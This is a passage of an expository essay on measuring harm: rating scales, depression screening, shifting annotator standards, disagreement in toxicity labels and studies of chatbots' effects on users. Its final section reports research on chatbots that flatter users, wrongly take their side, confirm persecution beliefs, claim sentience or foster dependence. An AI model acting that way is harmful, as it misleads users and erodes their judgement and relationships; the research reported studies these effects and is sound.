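This argument is mathematically correct, but it doesn't show that people's scales are bent enough to reverse a given result. *A Happy Probability* (2024) suggests asking how close ratings come to having equal steps, rather than whether the steps are exactly equal. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) uses experiments on how people use scales to decide which distortions are realistic, then applies those distortions to published findings about well-being. Experiments of this kind suggest only mild bending, which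 leaves the direction of most published effects unchanged but often alters their relative sizes. A researcher may therefore be fairly safe in concluding that threats and insults both increase distress, but much less safe in concluding that a threat is as bad as three insults. Relative sizes matter for any classifier that adds up harm scores or weighs one kind of harm against another.

### What people do after giving a low number

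Economists have often dismissed data on feelings because nobody can check a feeling directly. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) responded by testing whether people's satisfaction in one year predicted "get-me-out-of-here" actions, as they call them, by the next, such as leaving a job, a home or a partner. They used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia for up to 34 years. They also looked at hospital stays.

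People who gave lower satisfaction ratings were more likely to leave, and the relationship was nearly linear. In an example from Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*, people who rated their job satisfaction 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting. In nine out of twelve comparisons, a single satisfaction rating predicted the outcome better than a set of social and economic facts that included income, education and marital status. Some of those margins were tiny, and the social and economic facts predicted hospital stays better in two of the three countries.

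These results make it very hard to argue that the ratings are meaningless, but they are weaker evidence that Maria's 4 means the same as Tom's 4. The main analyses compare people with themselves. They test, for example, whether Tom is more likely to quit in a year when his rating is below his own average. He could use the scale in a way that nobody else does and still fit the pattern.

The straight line is also less conclusive than it looks, because a nonlinear rating scale could still produce one if the chance of leaving doesn't rise evenly with unhappiness. Leaving also isn't the same as being harmed. Someone who quits a miserable job may be much better off for it, while someone who can't afford to leave may be worst off.

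### Asking what the pain stops you doing

Another approach is to define each number by how pain affects daily life. The Functional Pain Score runs from 0 to 10 and describes the effect of each level on sleep, everyday activities and conversation. A 10 means the patient can't move or talk because of the pain. Patients no longer have to imagine the worst pain possible, and if someone who reports a 10 is chatting on the phone, a nurse has reason to ask about the rating.

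In *Assessment of Functional Pain Score by Comparing to Traditional Pain Scores*, Adeboye, Hart and colleagues (2021) gave 49 patients this functional scale and the ordinary 0-to-10 scale the day after a hip or knee replacement. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.63, and the average was 3.65 on the functional scale and 4.53 on the ordinary one. Clearer definitions may have lowered the scores, as the researchers think, but the study does not show which score was closer to the pain the patients felt. The study was also small and limited to one hospital, and some patients may need help with the wording.

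The functional scale also measures something slightly different. A stubborn patient who gets dressed in agony could score lower than one who stays in bed with moderate pain. This makes the scale worse for measuring feeling, but it may be better for measuring harm, because losing sleep and being unable to work are bad in themselves on many views of welfare. The equivalent for online abuse would be to ask people whether a message kept them awake or made them stay off the site for a week.

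### Questionnaires and clinical interviews

Researchers have compared distress questionnaires with more thorough assessments. One such questionnaire, the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9), asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had nine symptoms of depression, such as low mood or poor sleep. Total scores range from 0 to 27, and 10 or more is the usual threshold for checking someone for depression.

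*Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) pooled 44 studies with 9,242 participants who had also had a clinical interview, in which a trained interviewer can rephrase questions and follow up on the answers. 24.6% of participants scored at or above the questionnaire's cutoff of 10, while 12.1% had major depression according to the interview. Even if everyone with depression had scored 10 or more, about half of the people who did so would not have had it.

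People can answer honestly and score above the cutoff without being diagnosed, because the cutoff is set low so that doctors miss few cases. The questionnaire also doesn't establish whether the symptoms disrupt a person's life or come from another illness, both of which a clinician considers before making a diagnosis. A new father who ticks "trouble sleeping" and "little energy" may be right about both and still not be depressed. *Depression prevalence based on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* found a similar gap for a questionnaire used with women around childbirth, where 22.2% scored at or above a cutoff of 10 and 9.0% were diagnosed by interview.

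On average, raising the PHQ-9 cutoff to 14 brought estimates closest to those from the interviews. But the right correction varied so much between studies that the estimate in a new one could be more than 13 percentage points too high or too low. Levis and colleagues concluded that the error in an individual study can't be corrected statistically.

The usual cutoff of 10 is sometimes too high. *The validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire for screening depression* tested 676 patients at South African clinics, and interviewers diagnosed 11.5% of them with a current depressive episode. Only 42% of those diagnosed scored 10 or more. Counting everyone who scored at least 10 as depressed would have put the rate of depression at about 8%, whereas in the pooled studies the same method greatly overestimated it.

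Even when two measures give similar totals, they may count different people. In a survey of 4,483 German adults, *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* found a rate of 2.7% using a stricter scoring rule for the questionnaire and 3.9% using a standardised interview. But only 38% of the people identified by the interview also met the questionnaire's rule. A developer who compared only the two rates would miss this disagreement.

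An interview is only partly an outcome check, because the interviewer still relies largely on what the patient says. But the interviewer asks more questions and applies their own judgement to the answers.

### When threats become rare

Standards differ between people, but one person's standard can also shift without that person noticing. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers gradually made blue ones rarer for some of the students. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The others, who kept seeing the same mix, judged the dots as before.

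Neither warning people nor paying them to be consistent prevented this. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed. The same widening occurred with 800 computer-generated faces, where people began to see neutral faces as threatening once threatening ones became rare. In another experiment, participants played the part of an ethics committee and read 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

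*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) later reproduced the effect, but only without feedback. In a preregistered experiment with coloured dots, the share of blue dots fell abruptly from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people widened their idea of blue, as before, but they narrowed it when the computer told them after each dot whether they had been right. The narrowing fits older research on airport baggage screening, where people miss more weapons when weapons are rare. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had done the feedback session first showed no widening afterwards.

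Two other findings suggest that the effect isn't universal. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, by Albrecht and Spektor, cites studies in which people's standards shifted for women's body size but not for men's, and an experiment by Levari in which the effect shrank or vanished when the rare category came to include more extreme examples. One of the original researchers worked on the replication with feedback. A FORRT page, also titled *Prevalence-induced concept change*, nominates the 2018 study for replication and still invites collaborators. The evidence is stronger for simple judgements about colours and shapes than for judgements about threats and ethics.

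People who label online comments usually get no feedback, because nobody knows the right answer. So if a forum becomes more polite, its moderators may start flagging remarks they once let through, and this year's labels won't mean the same as last year's. A model may not change in the same way. When Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on artificial data in which one category became rare, the network applied that category more narrowly and missed 39% of the rare cases.

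Whole societies may also shift their standards over decades. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam used the term "concept creep" to describe how ideas such as abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice have come to cover new kinds of behaviour and milder cases. The dot experiments offer one possible explanation, though a few hundred judgements in a laboratory differ greatly from thirty years of cultural change. Levari and colleagues note that some people see the wider concepts as political correctness and others as social awakening.

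Critics of the idea object that the word "creep" implies that the old boundary was right. When Charles Hardy told Teresa Harris he had only been joking, many of their contemporaries would have agreed with him, and a wider idea of harassment corrected their mistake. Evidence about what happens to people subjected to a newly included behaviour could show whether it does damage, but complaint rates can't. If complaints on a forum stay level for ten years, its users may be behaving as they did at the start, or they may have become kinder while their threshold for reporting fell.

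## What do annotators' ratings of offence and harm measure?

Even an annotator whose standards never shift may label a comment "harmful" because she guesses it would upset somebody else or judges that it breaks a rule, rather than because it makes her uncomfortable.

### "Offensive", "hateful" or "toxic"

Before their main survey of what Americans consider toxic, Kumar and colleagues tested three words that researchers often use for the same kind of comment. They asked online workers what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic", showing each worker only one of the words. Two people then sorted the 225 usable answers by theme. The table gives a range where their counts differed.

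| What people look for | Offensive | Hateful | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 42–44% | 55% | 58–62% |
| Attacks on identity, such as racism | 33–35% | 39–41% | 33–34% |
| Swearing or obscenity | 21% | 12% | 19% |
| Threats | 11% | 11% | 16% |
| Off-topic or unconstructive remarks | 3% | 0% | 9–11% |

The words overlap, but annotators don't treat them as synonyms. People who saw "hateful" mentioned swearing less often, and none mentioned comments that were merely off-topic. With about 75 answers per word, the smaller differences could be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues chose "toxic" for the main survey because people understood it most broadly. A broad word suits a survey of everything people object to, but a threat and an unhelpful remark then get the same label.

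In the main survey, five people rated each comment. Even when all five considered a comment toxic, they chose the same reasons from a list that included insults, threats and profanity only 0.4% of the time. Participants said they personally wouldn't want to see 37% of the comments they had rated at least slightly toxic. They were apparently willing to see the rest, so many of their ratings probably didn't describe a feeling they wanted to avoid.

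Agreement also depends on how researchers divide up the question. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) describes a pilot study with 24 annotators in two groups. One group decided whether each comment met the definition of hate speech in Malta's criminal code. The other labelled separate features of each comment, such as whether it targeted a minority and whether it contained a threat, and the researchers used those labels to derive a yes or no answer. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.54 with the single question and 0.69 with the narrower ones. Some of the disagreement in the first group therefore seems to have come from the question itself.

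### Harmful to me, or to other people?

For *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 annotators, chosen for a mix of ages, genders and ethnicities. Each annotator saw about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, along with the text prompt that had produced each one. The prompts came from a collection that people had written to get harmful pictures out of image generators. Annotators rated how "harmful or offensive" they found each image, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "completely", and then how harmful or offensive "any other people" would find it.

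Most annotators (79%) gave higher average ratings for other people than for themselves, and for 24% the gap was more than half a point. Another 11% gave higher average ratings for themselves, and the remaining 10% had identical averages.

These annotators may have been right that other people would react more strongly, since people who volunteer for a study that warns them about violent and sexual images could be hardier than the public. But if the 637 annotators were typical, their own average rating shows how other people react, and their predictions were too high. The wording may also have raised the second rating, because "any other people" can mean the average person or the most sensitive person an annotator can imagine. Wang and colleagues did not tell annotators whom to picture, and they point out that different groups may have pictured different people.

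| Average rating, from 0 to 4 | For themselves | For other people |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| White annotators | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Latinx annotators | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| East Asian annotators | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| South Asian annotators | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Black annotators | 1.09 | 1.23 |

Groups differed more in their own reactions than in their predictions of other people's. Women's ratings for themselves were 0.21 points above men's, but their ratings for other people were only 0.08 points higher. The gap between Black and White annotators shrank from 0.39 points to 0.19. A developer who asked only about other people would see half of these differences or less. The difference between women and men barely changed when the researchers left out 350 sexual or gender-related images, so women weren't simply reacting to pictures of women.

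Many labelling tasks ask only whether something is harmful, without specifying to whom. Suppose an image makes Maria and Tom slightly uneasy, and both expect it would badly upset someone who had survived an assault. Maria labels it harmless because she is thinking of her own reaction, while Tom labels it harmful because he is thinking of a survivor's. The developer records a disagreement, even though Maria and Tom had the same reaction and made the same prediction about survivors.

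Even an annotator's rating for herself isn't purely a measure of her discomfort. She may think a stereotype harms society without being upset by it. The annotators' 5,372 comments on the images show what else influenced the ratings. One request was for red paint over a sleeping man, and several annotators pointed out that anyone who hadn't read the request would see blood. Others treated technical faults as harm, calling distorted faces disturbing, and one took a distorted face as a sign of pain. Words related to fear were also common in comments on images that annotators had classed as not harmful.

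### Predicting what offends the other side

Nobody could check the predictions about "other people", because the question didn't say who they were. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) made checking them possible by naming the group. Its 753 annotators, split fairly evenly between Democrats, Republicans and independents, rated 2,310 YouTube comments on American news videos. About 20 people, including at least six from each group, rated each comment, saying whether it offended them and whether it would offend people in the other two groups.

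The researchers then compared each group's majority prediction with the majority answer of the group it was about. They used Cohen's kappa, another scale on which 0 means chance agreement.

| Agreement between | General politics | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' and Republicans' own reactions | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Republicans' reactions and Democrats' predictions of them | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
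| Democrats' reactions and Republicans' predictions of them | 0.38 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Republicans' and independents' predictions about Democrats | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

On general politics, Democrats' predictions of how Republicans would react matched Republicans' actual reactions at 0.37, hardly better than the 0.34 for Democrats' reports of their own feelings.

The abortion results are worse. Republicans and independents agreed fairly well about which comments would offend Democrats, at 0.57, the highest figure in the table. But neither group's predictions matched Democrats' actual reactions, with agreement of −0.05 for Republicans and 0.00 for independents. A developer who hired only Republicans and independents to label comments on Democrats' behalf would see good agreement and have no reason to suspect that the labels were wrong.

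Party loyalty probably doesn't explain all of the scores near zero. Democrats and independents agreed more than any other two groups about their own reactions to general politics, at 0.43, yet scored −0.04 on guns. A majority among six or seven people can easily change. Kappa can also be very low when people agree on nearly every item. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of two annotators who agree on 99 posts out of 100 but have a kappa of 0, because one marked every post as harmless.

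People can mean well and still wrongly predict what others will find harmful. In the study by Wang and colleagues, one image came from a request containing a racial slur against Black people. All the Black annotators labelled the image safe, and all the others labelled it unsafe.

### Attitudes and past experience

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested whether annotators' beliefs explain their ratings. In the study, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained swearing, and five were harmless posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. Participants then answered questionnaires about their values and politics.

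Participants' scores on a questionnaire about racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists, were the strongest predictor of how they rated the prejudiced posts. People with higher scores rated the posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. Conservatives also gave lower ratings than liberals (−0.44), and people who thought hate speech harms its targets gave higher ones (0.53). Race mattered less, with Black participants rating the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants 3.59.

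The largest correlation arises partly because the questionnaire and the rating task measured nearly the same thing. One of the posts argued that racism against Black people isn't a big deal, and someone who believes that is unlikely to call the post racist. This overlap makes the result less surprising, but it also shows that the ratings recorded opinions about race as well as whatever people felt as they read.

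The pattern reversed for swearing. Conservatives found it somewhat more offensive than liberals did (0.17), as did people with traditional values (0.25). So neither greater overall sensitivity in one group nor a general habit of choosing high or low numbers can explain the results. A second study with 173 people and 571 posts again linked racist beliefs to lower ratings of prejudiced posts, but found no clear link between politics and those ratings.

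Ratings also vary with past experience of harassment. Among the 17,280 people surveyed by Kumar and colleagues, those who had been targets of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds of rating a comment as toxic, after adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics. If someone who had not been targeted had a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, a similar person who had been targeted would have a 39% chance. People who had seen others targeted were less likely to call a comment toxic, with odds 0.78 times as high. The researchers suggest that targets empathise with potential victims, while witnesses may have got used to abuse or may compare each comment with worse ones they have seen.

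Participants answered the questions about their past after rating the comments, which may have affected what they remembered. The higher ratings from targets may also reflect a low threshold for toxicity rather than an effect of being attacked. Someone with a low threshold may label more comments toxic and also remember more messages as attacks. But that person should also remember seeing more attacks on others, so witnesses should have given higher ratings too, and they gave lower ones.

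Other characteristics had effects of a similar size. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants, and 1.84 times as high for people who called religion very important as for those who said it wasn't important. These two groups may well have objected to different comments, so a developer who recruits more sensitive annotators is also choosing which kinds of comments they will object to.

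### How much do group differences explain?

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) reported ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries. Each person rated 40 English-language comments from 0 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive). The average rating ranged from 1.19 in Arab countries to 0.80 in both Oceania and a group made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam.

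These differences were statistically clear but small compared with those between individuals. Region accounted for 0.7% of the variance in ratings, country for 2.9%, and individual differences for 39.5%. Two people from the same country could therefore easily differ more than the averages of two countries. People who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm gave slightly higher ratings. Each extra point on a five-point questionnaire about this concern went with a rating 0.14 points higher.

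Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the rest used their own judgement. The definition reduced the differences between regions but didn't remove them. Everyone in the study read English well, so the results may not hold for people who encounter insults mainly in another language.

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, asked 100 people to rate the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top. An AI model had written versions of each request at eleven levels, from harmless to clearly harmful. People disagreed most about requests from the middle of that range to fairly near the top. One was a question about which tools the academic literature on self-harm mentions most often, which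 a nurse or someone in danger could ask.

Annotators' characteristics, including their demographics, values and experience of online abuse, explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings. Including combinations of these characteristics raised this to 6.9%. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved crime or danger to children, explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues note that their study's design limited how much annotators' characteristics could explain, because most of the variation came from the requests.

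The 2.3% is compatible with the 39.5% in the cross-cultural study because it covers only what a list of known characteristics can predict. The 39.5% covers everything that makes one person's ratings consistently higher than another's, including habits in using the rating scale. A developer who records age, gender and politics will therefore miss most of the difference between individuals. Asking people to rate a few examples first may work much better. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) cites research by Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) in which an annotator's earlier judgements predicted their later ones far better than demographic details did.

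Which groups give higher ratings also depends on the material. More educated and more liberal participants rated the AI requests as less harmful. But in the survey by Kumar and colleagues, people with advanced degrees were more likely than those with only a high school education to call a comment toxic, and in the 15-post study, liberals gave higher ratings to prejudice against Black people.

Participants in the *PLURIHARMS* study judged what might happen if a system answered each request. None of them was the target of an insult, and predicting consequences needn't involve any discomfort. Other things being equal, requests linked to physical danger or crime tended to get higher ratings, and those linked to psychological harm tended to get lower ones. That may be a sensible ranking of these particular requests, but it could also mean that annotators underrate damage they find hard to picture.

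### Reminding people of their own lives

Munir and colleagues tested whether annotators rate posts differently after thinking about their own experiences. They wrote 30 ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. The posts contained no slurs or open threats, but people with direct experience of the subject might read them differently from others. Each of 104 annotators rated ten posts on a scale from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful).

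Before labelling, 60 of the annotators read a short story about a public dispute and discussed it with a chatbot, which asked about their connection to the subject. The chatbot's software then used each annotator's answers to write a short first-person account, which the annotator could reread while labelling. The other 44 went straight to labelling.

Annotators who had this conversation gave an average harm rating of 3.12 and called posts "clearly harmful" in 17.3% of ratings, compared with 2.78 and 9.5% in the other group. They also agreed with each other less, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07 rather than 0.11. Both values are very low because the researchers had chosen posts likely to divide people.

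About half of the annotators had direct experience of the subject, such as migrants who rated posts about immigration, but their harm ratings were not clearly higher than the others'. Talking about their own lives seems to have affected annotators' ratings more than having direct experience did. Those who didn't meet the criteria for direct experience often drew on something else, such as their social class or where they grew up.

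People may also have inferred from the conversation that the researchers wanted them to find harm. Munir and colleagues think the fall in agreement counts against this, since such an inference should push everyone's ratings the same way. Their argument fits the posts about gender, where the average rating hardly changed but the ratings became more spread out. For posts about religion, however, the average rose from 2.53 to 3.33 and the spread stayed about the same, as would be expected if people had made that inference. Ratings might also have diverged because the chatbot led people's conversations in different directions.

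The experiment was small, but it shows that a label depends partly on what the annotator was thinking about just beforehand. It doesn't show which set of labels was more accurate. If a migrant rates a post as harmless at the end of a long batch and as harmful after talking about her own arrival in the country, neither rating is obviously wrong.

### Asking the same person twice

Asking annotators to rate the same items again is the simplest way to measure how much of a rating is chance. Suppose Maria and Tom each label 100 comments and label them again a month later. Each changes ten answers, and in each session they disagree with each other on 30 comments. Random slips at that rate would make two people who held the same view disagree on only about ten comments, so the other 20 disagreements need a different explanation.

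Hate-speech researchers have seldom run this test. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) found no earlier labelling project in the field that had checked whether individual annotators labelled consistently, and argues that such checks would complement the usual comparison between annotators. The studies of attitudes, politics and culture described above didn't include this check either.

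Some indirect evidence suggests that annotators are consistent. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six people labelled TikTok content for hostility to immigrants, first in a trial and then in the main project. One flagged 34–37% of items across the two phases, while the others flagged 16–29%. This looks like a stable personal threshold, although the totals don't show whether that person would flag the same item twice. Munir and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, which found that disagreement was reproducible when people judged whether one sentence follows from another, a much less emotional task than judging abuse.

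An annotator who always overestimates how fragile other people are would easily pass a consistency test. Inconsistent answers are a clearer warning, but they may mean that the annotator was careless or that her view changed.

### Is disagreement noise?

*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the two experienced annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Many labelling projects face this kind of disagreement. The project's managers could retrain the newcomer or ask whether the other two had been missing something.

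Researchers who treat disagreement as noise would usually retrain a new annotator who disagrees with the others, or give her answers less weight. For some of the labels in a hate-speech dataset, *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) settled disagreements between two annotators by taking the answer of the more "reliable" one, meaning the one who had agreed with others more often in the past. This is a good way to catch people who click at random, but it also penalises anyone who regularly notices something the majority doesn't.

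Training can make annotators agree much more often. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* describes a project in Myanmar whose annotators knew the country's politics well but weren't experts on hate speech. Over four rounds of training, agreement within pairs rose from 68.75% to 93%. When annotators are applying a law or a website's policy, there is usually a correct answer, and those who misread the rule are mistaken. But people can learn to apply a rule they still think is wrong, so agreement after training doesn't show that they had been mistaken about what hurts.

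Supporters of the opposing view, perspectivism, think people with different lives can reach different and equally legitimate judgements about the same text. They want datasets to keep the whole range of answers, because a majority vote can erase a minority's well-founded objections. Their best evidence is that disagreement follows patterns that random mistakes wouldn't explain. For example, conservatives are stricter about swearing and more lenient about racism.

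Different explanations of a disagreement call for different tests.

| Why two annotators disagree | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| One of them slipped | Answers change when they see the comment again |
| They understood the question differently | They agree once someone defines the terms |
| They lacked context | They agree after reading the whole conversation |
| One of them gives high ratings to everything | The gap is about the same for every kind of comment |
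| They have different views or feelings | The gap is stable, survives a clear definition and depends on the content |
| The comment would injure only one of them | An outcome check finds injury in one and not the other |

Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, tried to sort annotators' disagreements by cause. A trained linguist examined 2,574 tweets on which five annotators had disagreed about offensiveness. She attributed 1,699 of the disagreements mainly to the annotators' own beliefs and sensitivities, 503 to ambiguity such as sarcasm, 360 to missing information and 12 to carelessness. One tweet with missing information read only "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:" because the rest of the thread wasn't included.

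Carelessness was rare partly because the project had already screened out poor workers. The linguist also had to infer the causes from the tweets, without asking the annotators to explain their answers. A second linguist classified 200 of the tweets and agreed only moderately with the first (kappa = 0.59). About 40% of the tweets seemed to have more than one cause. Even so, only a very large error would make carelessness the main explanation in this dataset.

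The perspectivists are therefore probably right that, once a project has removed careless workers and clarified its questions, much of the remaining disagreement reflects real differences between people. But people may differ in their opinions without differing in how much a comment hurts them. A white participant who denies that racism exists and rates a racist post as harmless is reporting his opinion accurately, but his rating is very weak evidence of how the post would affect a Black reader. Keeping the rating in the dataset as a separate perspective doesn't change that.

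None of the annotation studies described here measures injury. They compare ratings with other ratings, or with annotators' beliefs and backgrounds, and none follows people who received messages like those rated to see what happened to them. It is therefore unclear why people who have been harassed give higher ratings. They may recognise dangerous messages that others overlook, or such messages may harm them more because of what they have already been through. They may also have learned to expect hostility where there is none. A developer who gives their answers extra weight is assuming that one of the first two explanations is right.

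## When are people harmed without complaint, or upset without being harmed?

Chatbot researchers have begun to do the follow-up that annotation studies lack. They randomly assign people to different chatbots, ask how much they liked the conversations, and check on them days or weeks later. In several of these experiments, people preferred the chatbot that seems to have been worse for them.

### Chatbots that take your side

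A sycophantic chatbot flatters its users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. In an example from Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), someone had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

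The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined themselves in a quarrel of this sort and read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

| After discussing a real quarrel | Flattering chatbot compared with critical chatbot |
|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher |
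| Stated likelihood of using it again | 13% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |

The study uses willingness to make amends as a proxy for welfare, and participants only reported what they expected to do. Nobody checked whether they went on to apologise or whether their friendships survived. The closest measure of behaviour came from letters written to the other person in the quarrel. In their letters, 75% of the writers apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after flattering ones.

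Apologising isn't always good for the person who does it, either. Members of the Reddit forum had judged that the people in the imagined quarrels were wrong. For the real quarrels, Cheng and colleagues (2025 preprint) deliberately asked for ambiguous situations, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral answers as agreement. Some of the gap may therefore exist because criticism made people more willing to apologise, rather than because flattery made them less willing.

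Complaints would not have exposed the flattery, since participants rated both chatbots as equally objective, according to Stanford.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study in which 1,364 Americans either discussed their personal lives with an assigned chatbot every other day or used none. One chatbot was flattering, and another was neutral, offering several points of view without taking sides. People with the flattering chatbot felt better after their conversations and more understood than people with the neutral one, but they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They spent just as much time with other people, so the difference seems to lie in how they felt about that time. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried flattering,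 neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the flattering one.

The drop in satisfaction is small and self-reported, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory. But no user could have complained about it. A woman who rates her social life at 5.5 cannot know that she would have rated it at 5.7 with a different chatbot. The difference shows only when researchers compare whole groups.

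### A thumbs-up for a false belief

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in real conversations instead of experiments. They used an AI system to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They considered people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality were inaccurate, their value judgements weren't authentically their own, or their actions didn't fit their values.

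Most conversations showed no sign of this. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. But in some alarming cases, Claude confirmed users' stories of persecution, declared their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote romantic messages for them word for word, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges.

The team then looked at more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types of disempowerment risk, interactions with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

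The researchers also looked for signs that users had been harmed, not only put at risk. They describe about 50 cases in which users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and often acted on them, for instance by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most of these users still held the belief and expressed no regret. In about 50 other cases, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, with some writing, "It wasn't me."

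Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs received more thumbs-up ratings than average, while those in which users had acted against their own values received far fewer. People apparently complain when they realise something has gone wrong. But they can't recognise a belief as false and still hold it, so people who have been misled are the least likely to report it.

Only some users leave these ratings, and each rating applies to a whole conversation. The classifier also made mistakes, and because it saw one conversation at a time, it would have missed someone who regretted a decision a month later. A hedonist would accept this use of inaccurate beliefs as a proxy for lower welfare only if the beliefs eventually made people less happy.

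*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 390,000 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of whom belonged to a support group. About 15% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in about 21% of their messages. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations.

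The logs can't show how often chatbots reinforce delusions, because the researchers chose people who already believed they had been harmed. They also can't show how much the chatbot caused the delusions, since someone may start talking to a chatbot day and night because they are becoming ill. But they do show why the timing of a report matters. A user may be delighted with a conversation while it is reinforcing a delusion, then months later tell a support group that the same conversation seriously harmed them.

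### Following advice that doesn't help

People may also like advice that makes no difference. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

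Those who followed the advice also rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale for making them feel better. But the same was true in the hobby group, perhaps because motivated people both follow advice and feel better anyway. On a well-being score combining standard questionnaires, people who had discussed a problem were no better off at follow-up than those who had chatted about hobbies. The advice would have seemed beneficial if judged only by whether people said it made them feel better.

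Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up, so this was a case of discomfort without measurable lasting harm.

Between 6% and 8% of participants went from below to above the usual cutoff for depression or anxiety during the study. The advice was probably not the cause, because the rate was about the same in the control group, whose members had only talked about their hobbies.

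Every group in the study used a chatbot, and a filter blocked potentially harmful replies. Participants' own reports were the only measure of their well-being and of whether they followed the advice. The results are good evidence that this advice didn't help more than small talk, but they don't show that it harmed anyone.

### Companions and loneliness

A single conversation may be too short to do much good or harm. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how much it tried to befriend people. At first, participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

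But they grew more attached. They became sadder about ending conversations and were more interested in having an AI companion in future than users of the colder versions were. Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it. In gambling and drug addiction, people can want something more without liking it more. In this trial, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Friendlier versions made this pattern more common, causing one extra case for every 23 people.

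The researchers also measured behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study, and 44% did. People in a parallel trial, who had only one conversation, were about half as likely to do so.

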